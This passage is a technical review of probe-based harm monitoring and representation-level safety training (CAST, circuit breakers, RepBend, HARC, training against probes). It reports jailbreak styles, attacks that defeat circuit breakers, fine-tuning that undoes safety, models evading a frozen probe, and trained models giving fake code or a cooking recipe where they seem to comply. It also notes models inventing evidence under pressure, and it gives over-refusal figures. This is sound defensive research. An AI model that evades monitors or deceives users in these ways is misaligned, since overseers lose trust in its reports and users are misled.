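Some of the compute figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the large model's design confidential. Among methods that need very little compute, the moving-average probe is still clearly the most efficient. It flags a prompt if any short stretch looks harmful, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal.

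The retrained layer and some full classifiers had similar test results, but the retrained layer did much worse on data like its training data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it generalised well because it used the large model's features. Linear probing behaved similarly in Kumar and colleagues' image tests.

However, the retrained layer and the smaller full classifier differ in both training method and model size. When Cunningham and colleagues trained every layer of the large model, it did slightly better on the test prompts than the versions with 1 to 16 retrained layers. Freezing the early features therefore saved a lot of computation but did not improve detection of unfamiliar attacks. These classifiers predicted words such as "harmful" and had no randomly initialized new head, so the theory gives less reason to expect distortion.

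In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave their fine-tuned classifiers a new linear head. The task was to recognise conversations that could lead to serious real-world consequences. These conversations include medical advice as well as harmful requests. GPT-4o wrote the training data, and the six test sets came from other sources, such as medical records and conversations with chatbots.

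Probes on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across the test sets. They beat fine-tuned classifiers with 1 billion parameters and a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, but did worse than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. The probes used about a million times less computation, not counting the computation that produces the chat model's activations.

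Llama-3.1-8B, fully fine-tuned with a new head, generalised better than a probe on a model almost nine times its size, which is evidence against severe distortion. The Gemma-3-12B result suggests the opposite, although McKenzie and colleagues say poor training settings may explain it. Neither comparison used the same model for both methods.

Probes and larger classifiers also work well together. McKenzie and colleagues matched the accuracy of running the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on every conversation by sending it only the 40% on which the probe was least certain. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe or a retrained layer to screen prompts for their largest classifier, which reduced computation more than tenfold with little loss in detection.

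### Probes and prompted models

A developer can also ask an ordinary chat model whether a request is harmful. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that activation probes beat three prompted models, including GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, on a set of harmful and harmless requests. The comparison favoured the probes because they were trained on the same dataset and the researchers had put little work into the chat models' instructions.

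When McKenzie and colleagues optimised their prompts more thoroughly and tested on unfamiliar data, the two largest prompted models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, had higher AUROCs than the probes.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows how much results can depend on the type of probe and the kind of unfamiliar data. The researchers fitted probes to Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They fitted most of them using only short prompts and conversations. They did not include a fine-tuned classifier. The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a monitor. The long prompts either hide a request in computer code or are harmless requests surrounded by code.

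| Error rate | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | Linear probe, average over tokens | Linear probe, highest moving average | Attention probe, highest-scoring window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Newly disguised attacks missed | 20.7% | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |

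The two linear probes use the same training method and read the same activations. One averages its scores over the whole prompt, while the other takes the highest moving average. The averaging probe failed almost completely on long attacks because it diluted the harm signal across hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, not because the activations lacked that signal. Its readout was unsuitable even though the features were informative and no fine-tuning had distorted anything.

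The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others and uses the highest-scoring window of ten tokens. It did better than prompted Flash on long attacks and known jailbreaks but missed about twice as many newly disguised attacks. Its error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for prompted Flash, on a combined score that heavily penalised false alarms in ordinary use. The probe cost over 10,000 times less to run. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, but the uncertainty was wide enough that the ranking may not hold.

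More varied training data can also fix a poor readout. Another attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained only on shorter prompts. Training on long prompts reduced this to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much. The researchers say all their methods remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

### How the number of labels matters

A linear probe has far fewer weights to fit than a full network, so it should need fewer labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes learned from small datasets about as efficiently as a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model and more efficiently than a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter one. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the test settings noticeably improved the probes, and with more they beat the best prompted model. But the researchers did not give the fine-tuned models these extra examples, which might have improved them just as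 much.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the effect of labels on 20 base models. They wrote six datasets of closely matched pairs, because probes on many public safety datasets come close to perfect scores with only 32 labels, often from wording alone. For Qwen2.5 models judging whether statements were true, they summarised the probe's error (1 minus its AUROC) as

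$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \left(0.5 - E(N)\right)\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $D$ is the number of labels and $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. The error starts at chance, 0.5, and falls towards a minimum that depends on the model.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with 100,000. For the 72-billion-parameter model, it predicts 0.82, 0.92 and 0.94. Predictions typically differ from the measured error by about 0.03. The same formula, with different constants, fits other model families and the datasets about harm.

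These figures are for a probe that reads every layer and token. A simpler probe that reads only one layer's last token gets close to its own minimum error with fewer labels, but the larger probe is more accurate when labels are plentiful. Wu and Wei did not test fine-tuned classifiers, so their results can't show how many labels full fine-tuning needs to beat a probe.

The mix of labels also matters when harmful examples are very rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding hundreds of negative examples raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 or more positive examples, the benefit to AUROC almost disappeared.

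A probe is usually the safer choice when there are few labels, but full fine-tuning of an equally large model can detect slightly more with tens of thousands of labels, as it did in Anthropic's test. Regardless of the number of labels, probes take far less compute to run, provided the chat model is already computing the activations.

### Testing the theory on refusals

Testing whether feature distortion affects refusal would require training the chat model itself. Researchers could start with a model that follows instructions but has had no safety training and find the earliest layer where a harm probe works well. They would freeze the network up to that layer and train only the later layers to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They would then train the whole network on the same data.

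For comparison, another copy would have all its layers trained from the start, with the same data, number of steps and learning rates. The learning rates need to match because a lower rate alone can make the features change less. A copy whose early layers are never trained would show whether the final stage helps at all.

The researchers would then test each copy on harmful requests in languages, formats and wordings absent from the training data, and on harmless requests that sound alarming. They would compare refusals at equal false-alarm rates and fit new probes to every copy. If the feature distortion account is right, the copy trained in stages should refuse more of the unfamiliar harmful requests, and the copy trained all at once should answer some requests in which a probe still detects harm.

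If the two copies refused equally often, distortion would probably not be an important cause. A gap in the safety data or a tendency to rely on simple wording cues could still explain their failures. The late layers, which are much more flexible than the linear head in the theory, can learn such cues while the early layers are frozen.

An easier test would be to take a model that has already had safety training and replace its early layers with those from before that training, while keeping the trained late layers. In the earlier worked example, the fine-tuned head is 0.668 and the original feature for the trained request is 0.6, so the swap lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.40, below the refusal threshold of 0.55. The output for the untrained request stays at 0.534 because its feature never changed. If the theory is right, the swap should weaken refusals on familiar prompts but have little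 effect on very unfamiliar ones. In a real transformer, mismatched layers could also disrupt replies in general, so researchers would need to test ordinary prompts as a control.

No published study appears to have run either test on refusals. Cunningham and colleagues came closest. They trained late layers on top of frozen early ones and compared the result with full training, but they did not then train the whole network from the fitted late layers, and they measured classification, not refusal. They kept the classifier separate because training the chat model itself could harm its other abilities and make it harder to update.

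## Training that ties recognition of harm to refusal

Behavioural fine-tuning trains a model to refuse but does not specify what inside the network should cause the refusal. Some researchers therefore try to make a harm signal in the activations lead to refusal. One way is to add this link while the model runs, which needs no training. Another is to change the weights using a loss that sets targets for activations as well as replies.

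### Adding refusal while the model runs

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, proposed a run-time method called CAST, which uses two vectors. The condition vector captures how activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal vector captures how they differ between the openings of refusals and of compliant answers. CAST measures the similarity $s$ between the prompt's activation at one layer and the condition vector. At a chosen set of layers, it then changes each activation $h$ to

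$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } s > \theta, \\ h & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the refusal vector, $\alpha$ sets its strength and $\theta$ is a threshold. At some layers harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones, and CAST reverses the rule.

In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3% and refusals of harmless ones only from 1.0% to 2.4%. But the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as those used to fit the condition vector. The condition can fail on less familiar prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025) found that it was triggered by most maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B, and that models with CAST scored 0% on two maths tests because they refused the questions.

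Detecting harm correctly doesn't guarantee a refusal either. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that when CAST detected harm in Falcon-Mamba, the vector it added made the model write repetitive text instead of refusing. The automated judge counted that text as compliance.

A fixed threshold also makes refusal less reliable in some languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three chat models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six languages with little text online, such as Yoruba and Khmer. A harm direction from the widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in most of the others, with AUROCs above 0.85. But harmful prompts in those languages scored lower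 along it, so they were less likely to reach the range in which the models refuse.

Aziz and colleagues therefore fitted a small classifier to the activations and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. Their method adds the harm direction when the classifier detects harm and removes it otherwise. With this method, the refusal rate across the six languages was on average 54.5 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The difference was 33.6 points with CAST and 34.1 points for the unmodified models. The models still answered some harmful prompts even with the direction added, so a weak harm signal was not the only problem.

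*$C$-$\Delta\Theta$* (2026) points out that CAST's standard implementation checks for harm only while the model reads the prompt. It therefore can't react to harm that becomes apparent only in the reply.

### Circuit breakers and RepBend

Circuit breakers act on the reply. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that the activations behind harmful text no longer support writing it. Let $h_0$ be an activation in the original model and $h$ the activation for the same text in the model being trained. The method uses one loss for harmful text and another for text that the model should handle as before:

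$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0, \cos(h, h_0)), \qquad L_{\text{keep}} = \lVert h - h_0 \rVert.$$

The first loss reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. It doesn't specify what the model should do instead, so the model may produce nonsense rather than a refusal. A model that refuses harmful requests rarely produces the activations this loss is meant to change, so Zou and colleagues also trained on harmful replies with the requests removed.

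Circuit breakers cut the average share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B carried out from 38.1% to 3.8%, across direct requests and nine kinds of attack. The model's score for ordinary conversation barely changed. Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, in which a probe reads every token of the reply and stops the model if it detects harm. On a smaller set of attacks, and at the same false-alarm rate, a linear probe cut the average from 32.6% to 9.0%, a small neural network to 6.8%, and circuit breakers to 3.1%. Stopping the model when a probe detected harm therefore gave most of the benefit, without changing how the model itself responds to harm.

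RepBend, which Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, comes closer to setting refusal as a target. Its loss has four terms:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s \rVert - \alpha \lVert v_u \rVert - \beta\, \overline{\cos}(A_u) + \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here $v_s$ is the change in activations on safe text, which includes refusals, and $v_u$ is the change on harmful replies. The first term keeps safe activations near their original values, and the second pushes harmful ones away from theirs. The third raises the average cosine similarity between all activations for harmful requests, whether the reply refuses or complies. Because the first term holds the refusals in place, the third should pull the harmful replies toward the refusals. The last term is a KL penalty on harmless text.

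In tests by Yousefpour and colleagues, RepBend cut the average success rate of eight kinds of harmful requests and attacks on Llama 3 8B from 34.0% to 3.1%. The model still answered 84.1% of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 85.1%. But RepBend sometimes produced gibberish, and its results could depend heavily on the weights of the four terms. The second term may contribute to this because it has no lower limit, so it always rewards pushing harmful activations further.

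### Harm signals in the reply

Neither loss directly requires a harm signal to come with a refusal signal. *HARC*, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, describes a method that tries to add this requirement. The method starts from four directions, each computed as a difference of means.

| Direction | Where the activations come from | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, in the prompt | Instruction token | Harmful minus harmless requests |
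| Refusal, in the prompt | Last template token | Harmful minus harmless requests |
| Harm, in the reply | Average of the first 32 reply tokens | Harmful minus harmless replies |
| Refusal, in the reply | Average of the first 32 reply tokens | Refusals minus harmful replies |

The two prompt directions follow earlier work on harm and refusal, but the two reply directions are new. The researchers obtained harmful replies from a model that normally refuses by removing its refusal direction. The 300 harmful requests came from AdvBench and the 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, so the prompt directions may partly reflect differences in style between the datasets.

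The researchers then measured how successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B scored along these directions. They studied three kinds of disguise.

| Disguise | Harm signal in the request | Refusal signal in the request | Harm signal in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewording the request | Lower than for harmless requests | High | High |
| Hiding the request in code | Low | Low | Moderate |

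When requests were reworded, the model didn't detect harm in the request but did detect it while writing the reply. This also happened, to a lesser extent, with requests hidden in code. The high refusal signal for reworded requests is harder to explain, because the model complied with them. A high score along the refusal direction doesn't always produce a refusal, which matters for a method that trains models to raise that score.

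The reply harm direction probably doesn't measure harmful text alone. At layer 27, its cosine with the reply refusal direction is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen2.5-7B. Given how the two directions are built, a positive cosine means refusals score higher for "harm" than harmful replies do. So the direction may also reflect the subject of the conversation, which a refusal and a harmful reply share.

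Two other studies support the finding with different methods. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paused Qwen2.5-7B during its replies, added the words "Note that this is", and measured how likely the model was to continue with "illegal and unethical". The probability was generally higher after harmful text. Checks during the reply separated harmful from harmless replies much better than a single check at the end. This method uses the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't depend on a probe.

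*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with a reply made of blank tokens and fill them in over several steps. A classifier on the activations of the unfinished reply caught many harmful requests that a classifier on the prompt had missed, but mainly for one kind of attack. For two other kinds, the prompt classifier accounted for most detections.

### How HARC trains the model

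HARC trains the model with LoRA on harmful and harmless prompts. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the instruction token and the harm direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

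so both cosines should reach at least the margin $m$, which HARC sets at 0.5. For a harmless prompt, neither cosine should be above zero:

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

In an example with invented numbers, the margin is 0.4 and a harmful prompt has cosines of 0.30 for harm and 0.05 for refusal. The loss is $0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45$, mostly because the refusal signal is weak. If training raises the refusal cosine to 0.25, the loss falls to 0.25. A harmless prompt with cosines of 0.08 for harm and −0.10 for refusal has a loss of 0.08, all from the harm signal.

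Despite the method's name, neither loss contains a term that depends on both cosines. Training pushes the refusal signal up equally hard whether the harm signal is strong or absent. The two signals rise together only because both targets are applied to the same prompts. A network could meet the refusal target by responding to alarming wording, as it could under ordinary refusal training. A loss with a penalty when the harm cosine exceeds the refusal cosine would tie the two signals more directly.

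HARC applies the same losses to the average activation over the first 32 reply tokens, using the reply directions. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{reply}} + 10\,L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{text}}.$$

The KL penalty applies only to harmless prompts. It has the largest weight because the researchers think general ability is the easiest thing to damage. The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on refusals of the harmful prompts, so HARC also trains on outputs.

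The method applies the direction losses only at a few layers. It scores each layer by multiplying four numbers:

$$\left(1-|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{ref}})|\right)\left(1-|\cos(v'_{\text{harm}}, v'_{\text{ref}})|\right)|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v'_{\text{harm}})|\,|\cos(v_{\text{ref}}, v'_{\text{ref}})|,$$

where a prime marks the reply version of a direction. A layer scores well if harm and refusal are nearly at right angles but each points the same way in the prompt and the reply. HARC starts with the two best layers and works up to four over the first 1,000 of its 4,000 training steps. It chose layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B.

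Training changes the activations, so the original directions become outdated. Every 200 steps, HARC computes new directions from the current model, blends them with the old ones by giving the new ones a weight of 0.3, and scores the layers again. After training, the harm and refusal directions were much closer together in the chosen layers and those after them. Requests with a persona or new wording had moved toward the plainly harmful ones, but requests hidden in code stayed close to the harmless ones.

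### Results beside other methods

The main tests used four kinds of attack. GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 (refuses or redirects) to 5 (fully complies), and the researchers rescaled the average grade to run from 0 to 1. They call the result an attack success rate, but 0.092 means an average grade of 1.37, not that 9.2% of attacks succeeded. The over-refusal figures are refusal rates on XSTest.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen: over-refusal |
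|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 0.109 | 0.632 | 0.091 |
| Plain fine-tuning on the same data | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.339 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 0.488 | 0.324 | 0.165 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.113 | 0.509 | 0.057 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.878 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.133 | 0.026 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 0.100 | 0.260 | 0.057 |

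HARC had the best combination of low attack success and low over-refusal. DPO blocked more attacks on Llama, but it also made the model refuse almost half of the harmless requests. HARC left average scores on knowledge, maths, coding and instruction-following tests almost unchanged, and three training runs gave similar results.

Some of the other methods may not have had a fair test. The researchers wrote their own version of RepBend, which refused every harmless XSTest request on Qwen. Yousefpour and colleagues found almost no extra over-refusal in their tests on other models, so the result may reflect RepBend's sensitivity to settings. The researchers' description of their CAST setup mentions a refusal vector but no condition vector, so they may have tested steering without the condition. DPO used different training data. Circuit breakers are the most informative comparison on Llama, where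 they did nearly as well as HARC against attacks and added almost no over-refusal. On Qwen they did much worse, even after the researchers tried other settings.

HARC also reduced attack success on larger models, from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen2.5-72B. But over-refusal rose slightly on both, from 0.048 to 0.065 for Llama and from 0.004 to 0.035 for Qwen. On CoCoNot, a second over-refusal test, Qwen's rate rose from 0.027 to 0.148. The researchers did not test the other methods at this size.

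### Which part of the loss does the work

The researchers trained versions with only some of the terms to find out what each one contributes. The attack figures here cover three of the four kinds of attack.

| Terms in the loss | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.492 | 0.109 | 0.631 | 0.091 |
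| Refusal text | 0.180 | 0.239 | 0.312 | 0.339 |
| Refusal text and KL | 0.233 | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| Refusal text, KL and prompt directions | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Refusal text, KL and reply directions | 0.113 | 0.078 | 0.217 | 0.104 |
| All four | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The two terms that concern only outputs, refusal text and the KL penalty, together account for about 70% of the fall in attack success on Llama and half of it on Qwen. The KL penalty also removes most of the over-refusal that training on refusal text causes. Adding the direction losses clearly lowers attack success further, especially on Qwen, where it falls from 0.400 to 0.173.

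Training on the prompt alone made the models as hard to attack as training at both positions did on Llama, and harder on Qwen. Using both positions reduced over-refusal by about one request in 250 on Llama and eight in 250 on Qwen. These results are weak support for the idea that the reply losses catch harm that the model missed in the request. The training data pair harmful requests with refusals, so if the reply losses are computed on those same refusals, they never train the model on a reply that has already turned harmful.

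Every version includes the refusal text, so it is unclear whether the direction losses alone would make a model refuse. Every version with direction losses also raises the harm and refusal signals together, so it is unclear whether raising only the refusal signal would work equally well. If it did, the benefit would come from a stronger push to refuse, not from a link with harm recognition.

### Where the method fails

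The researchers describe HARC as strengthening a harm signal that the model already has rather than creating one. The method has little effect when that signal is weak. For requests hidden in code, for example, the attack success rate fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen.

Their explanation is that the loss gives almost no gradient when an activation is at right angles to the harm and refusal directions. But the gradient of a cosine with respect to the activation $h$ has length $\sin\theta / \lVert h \rVert$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the direction, so it is largest at right angles. More likely, the training data contained few or no such requests, and what the model learned from plainly harmful ones did not carry over. Adding such requests to the training data might therefore help, though this would teach the model to recognise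 new cases of harm rather than link existing recognition to refusal.

HARC is also easy to undo. Further training on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama-3.1-8B to its original behaviour, about as quickly as it did for a model with plain refusal training. Circuit breakers partly resisted such training up to about 400 examples. The researchers suggest that HARC is fragile because it changes only a small part of the activations, which is also their explanation for why it does little damage to other abilities. Even further training that looks harmless can weaken HARC. Adding DPO on safety data nearly doubled attack success on Qwen, from 0.133 to 0.260.

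Other methods try to protect refusal during later fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a penalty that preserves how the model's activations already represent refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports that SAFEHOLD, the defence that trains on refusals alongside a user's data, reduced the average rotation of the harm direction from 54° to 20° and restored 63% to 83% of the lost probability of opening with a refusal. Both methods work only if the developer controls the later training, so they can't stop someone who has the model's weights.

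Finally, the researchers tested HARC only against existing attacks, not against attackers who know how it works and try to get around it. Such an attack defeated circuit breakers. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to one of the attacks in the original evaluation and raised its success rate to 100%. That attack requires access to the model's internals, so ordinary users of a chat service could not carry it out.

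## Training against a probe's score

HARC trains a model on written refusals as well as on its activations. Training can also rely on a probe's score alone, with no refusals to copy, but this risks lowering the score without improving the replies.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two chat models that carry out harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed using the method of Arditi and colleagues. The other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developers never trained it to refuse.

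### How the score becomes a loss

The researchers first ran each model on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with labelled answers. They fitted a linear probe at layer 19, giving every token the label of its whole reply. Training then repeats one cycle up to 50 times. The current model writes replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, the probe gives each reply token a score $z$, and one update to the model's LoRA weights reduces

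$$L = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max(0,\,1+z_t) + \beta L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $T$ is the set of reply tokens.

The first term is a hinge loss. A token with $z = 2$, which the probe marks as harmful, has a loss of 3. A token with $z = -0.5$ counts as harmless but still has a loss of 0.5, because the target is −1 or lower. A token with $z = -2$ has a loss of zero. The average over these three tokens is about 1.17. The slope of the loss is the same for the first two tokens, so training pushes both scores down equally hard until each reaches −1.

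The KL penalty compares the model with its original version on ordinary harmless exchanges, so it protects everyday answers without constraining harmful ones. The loss doesn't specify what a good reply is or use the prompts' labels, so replies to harmful and harmless prompts have the same target.

The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe. A frozen probe never changes. An updated probe continues fitting from its current weights after every change to the model, and a retrained probe starts from scratch each time. Both use the original 1,500 labelled replies, run through the current model. The researchers also tried a set of 16 probes that read non-linear features of the activations. The set flags a token if any one of the probes does.

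### Why a frozen probe fails

When the probe was frozen, its loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful replies. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which rates how much a reply helps with a harmful request from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 on 100 harmful prompts. The activations for harmful and harmless replies had shifted together across the probe's fixed boundary, but the two groups remained separate.

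The two-coordinate example from the start shows why this works. The harmful mean is (3, 1), the harmless mean is (1, 1), and the probe's score is the first coordinate minus 2. The harmful mean scores 1, which gives a loss of 2. If training lowers the first coordinate of every activation by 2, the means become (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with scores of −1 and −3. Both losses are now zero. The groups are as far apart as before, and the model can still write the same harmful text.

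Refitting the probe moves its boundary to the new midpoint, zero. The harmful mean scores 1 again and the loss returns to 2, so a shift that affects all text brings no lasting gain. Because each refit uses the same labelled replies, the reduction in loss is more lasting if the model's own replies stop resembling the harmful ones. Both helpful, harmless answers and nonsense meet this condition. HARC recomputes its directions during training for a similar reason.

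The updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90° during training. This doesn't show that the harm information moved that far, because quite different directions can detect the same property. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten probes on different samples of toxic and non-toxic replies from one unchanged model. The average cosine between pairs of probes was 0.25, or an angle of about 76°.

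### Harmfulness and general ability

For each training method, the researchers considered only checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that kept at least 95% of the model's original ability, measured as the unweighted average of scores on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions. From these, they chose the checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness on one set of prompts, then measured its harmfulness on 40 other prompts.

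| Training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: ability | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Updated probe | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Retrained probe | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

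The contrast between frozen and refitted probes is large in both models, but smaller differences are less reliable. When the researchers rescored the Llama model with one updated probe on the same 40 prompts, it got 0.35 instead of 0.22. The loss of ability is small partly because they excluded any checkpoint that had lost more than 5%.

DPO came fairly close to the refitted probes on Mistral but did much worse on Llama, where more pairs didn't help. In a separate comparison on Mistral that gave every method the same paired data, probe training reduced harmfulness more than DPO for the same loss of ability. DPO caught up only at 5,000 pairs.

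This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading activations, because probe training uses replies that the current model writes, including replies to prompts from another dataset, while DPO uses a fixed set of existing answers. A fairer control would use the same prompts and have a text classifier score the model's own replies.

Probe training also held up against two standard attacks, though neither was designed to defeat it. When an attacker supplied a compliant opening for the reply, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its normal safety training, scored 0.59 for harmfulness. The model trained with one updated probe scored 0.14, and the one trained with 16 scored 0.07. The hinge loss may help here because it covers every token of the reply, whereas Qi and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few. Against prompts with optimised extra text, DPO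 did best on Llama and the updated probes did best on Mistral.

Further training on just 400 ordinary, harmless conversations undid the improvement. The harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the original Llama model rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the probe training made only a small change to a model that still complies with harmful requests, and that the new training overrides this change.

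### Dangerous requests treated as innocent ones

At the chosen checkpoints with updated probes, the trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" in cooking is an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Asked to write a message harassing a colleague, it wrote a supportive one.

Other replies only appear to comply. When asked for a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency on someone's computer, a model wrote code that sets some variables and does nothing useful. Some replies change the subject, and a large share, especially from Mistral, are broken text, such as a list of numbers with nothing after them. All of these score low on StrongREJECT, so a low score doesn't mean the reply was good.

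*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a workshop paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports the same behaviour. It also uses models whose refusals were missing or removed, a KL penalty, and the same three ways of handling the probe. Given this overlap, it is very probably an earlier version of the same work, although the longer paper doesn't cite it, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

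Reinterpreting a request could be a way of acting on recognised harm. The trained models still answer ordinary questions, and they refused at most 6% of the harmless XSTest requests that sound alarming. The network must therefore distinguish most harmful requests from ordinary ones. But the low refusal rate is weak evidence that harmless requests get proper answers, because these models rarely refuse anything and could instead mishandle a harmless request by changing the subject.

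Two internal processes could explain the recipe. The network may represent the request as dangerous and use that information to steer the reply elsewhere, in which case it would be acting on recognised harm. Alternatively, training may have changed how the network interprets the request, so that "bomb" leads to cooking without any signal of danger playing a part.

Removing refusal directions from the models trained with updated probes changed their harmfulness by only −0.03 to +0.07, but raised the original Llama model's from 0.09 to 0.76. The new behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the usual refusal direction, though it could still depend on a harm signal. Researchers could test this by removing that signal at the instruction token and checking whether harmful replies return while ordinary ones stay the same.

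Even if the model does use the signal, a user who gets fake code or a recipe instead of a refusal has to work out that the model won't help. Training against a probe's harmfulness score can therefore make a model less open about what it is doing.

### Training against dishonesty

The researchers used the same approach to make Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. They fitted probes on examples in which a model was told to lie or be honest, and applied the loss at 16 layers. They then used 100 prompts from MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

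One MASK prompt calls for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. Before training, Qwen said that the dinosaur was real when asked directly, but under pressure it wrote the article and invented evidence. This is a gap between what a model states and what it does, although it concerns honesty rather than harm. After training, Qwen said that the dinosaur was "not a fabrication".

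The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe per layer, to 70% with 16 non-linear probes, and to 75% with a set of linear probes. General ability stayed about the same, and the replies remained coherent, unlike many from the harmfulness experiment.

These gains are probably somewhat too high. The researchers picked the most honest checkpoint from up to 30, using the same 100 prompts they report results on, so the chosen checkpoint may have scored well partly by chance. Each figure also has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The larger gains are hard to explain by chance alone, but the ranking of the three kinds of probe is uncertain.

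### What fresh probes still detect

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the models. The table shows how well these probes separated harmful from harmless replies, or dishonest from honest ones, in new examples from the original probe's data source.

| AUROC of a fresh linear probe | Mistral, harm | Llama, harm | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
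| After training with one updated probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training with 16 updated probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

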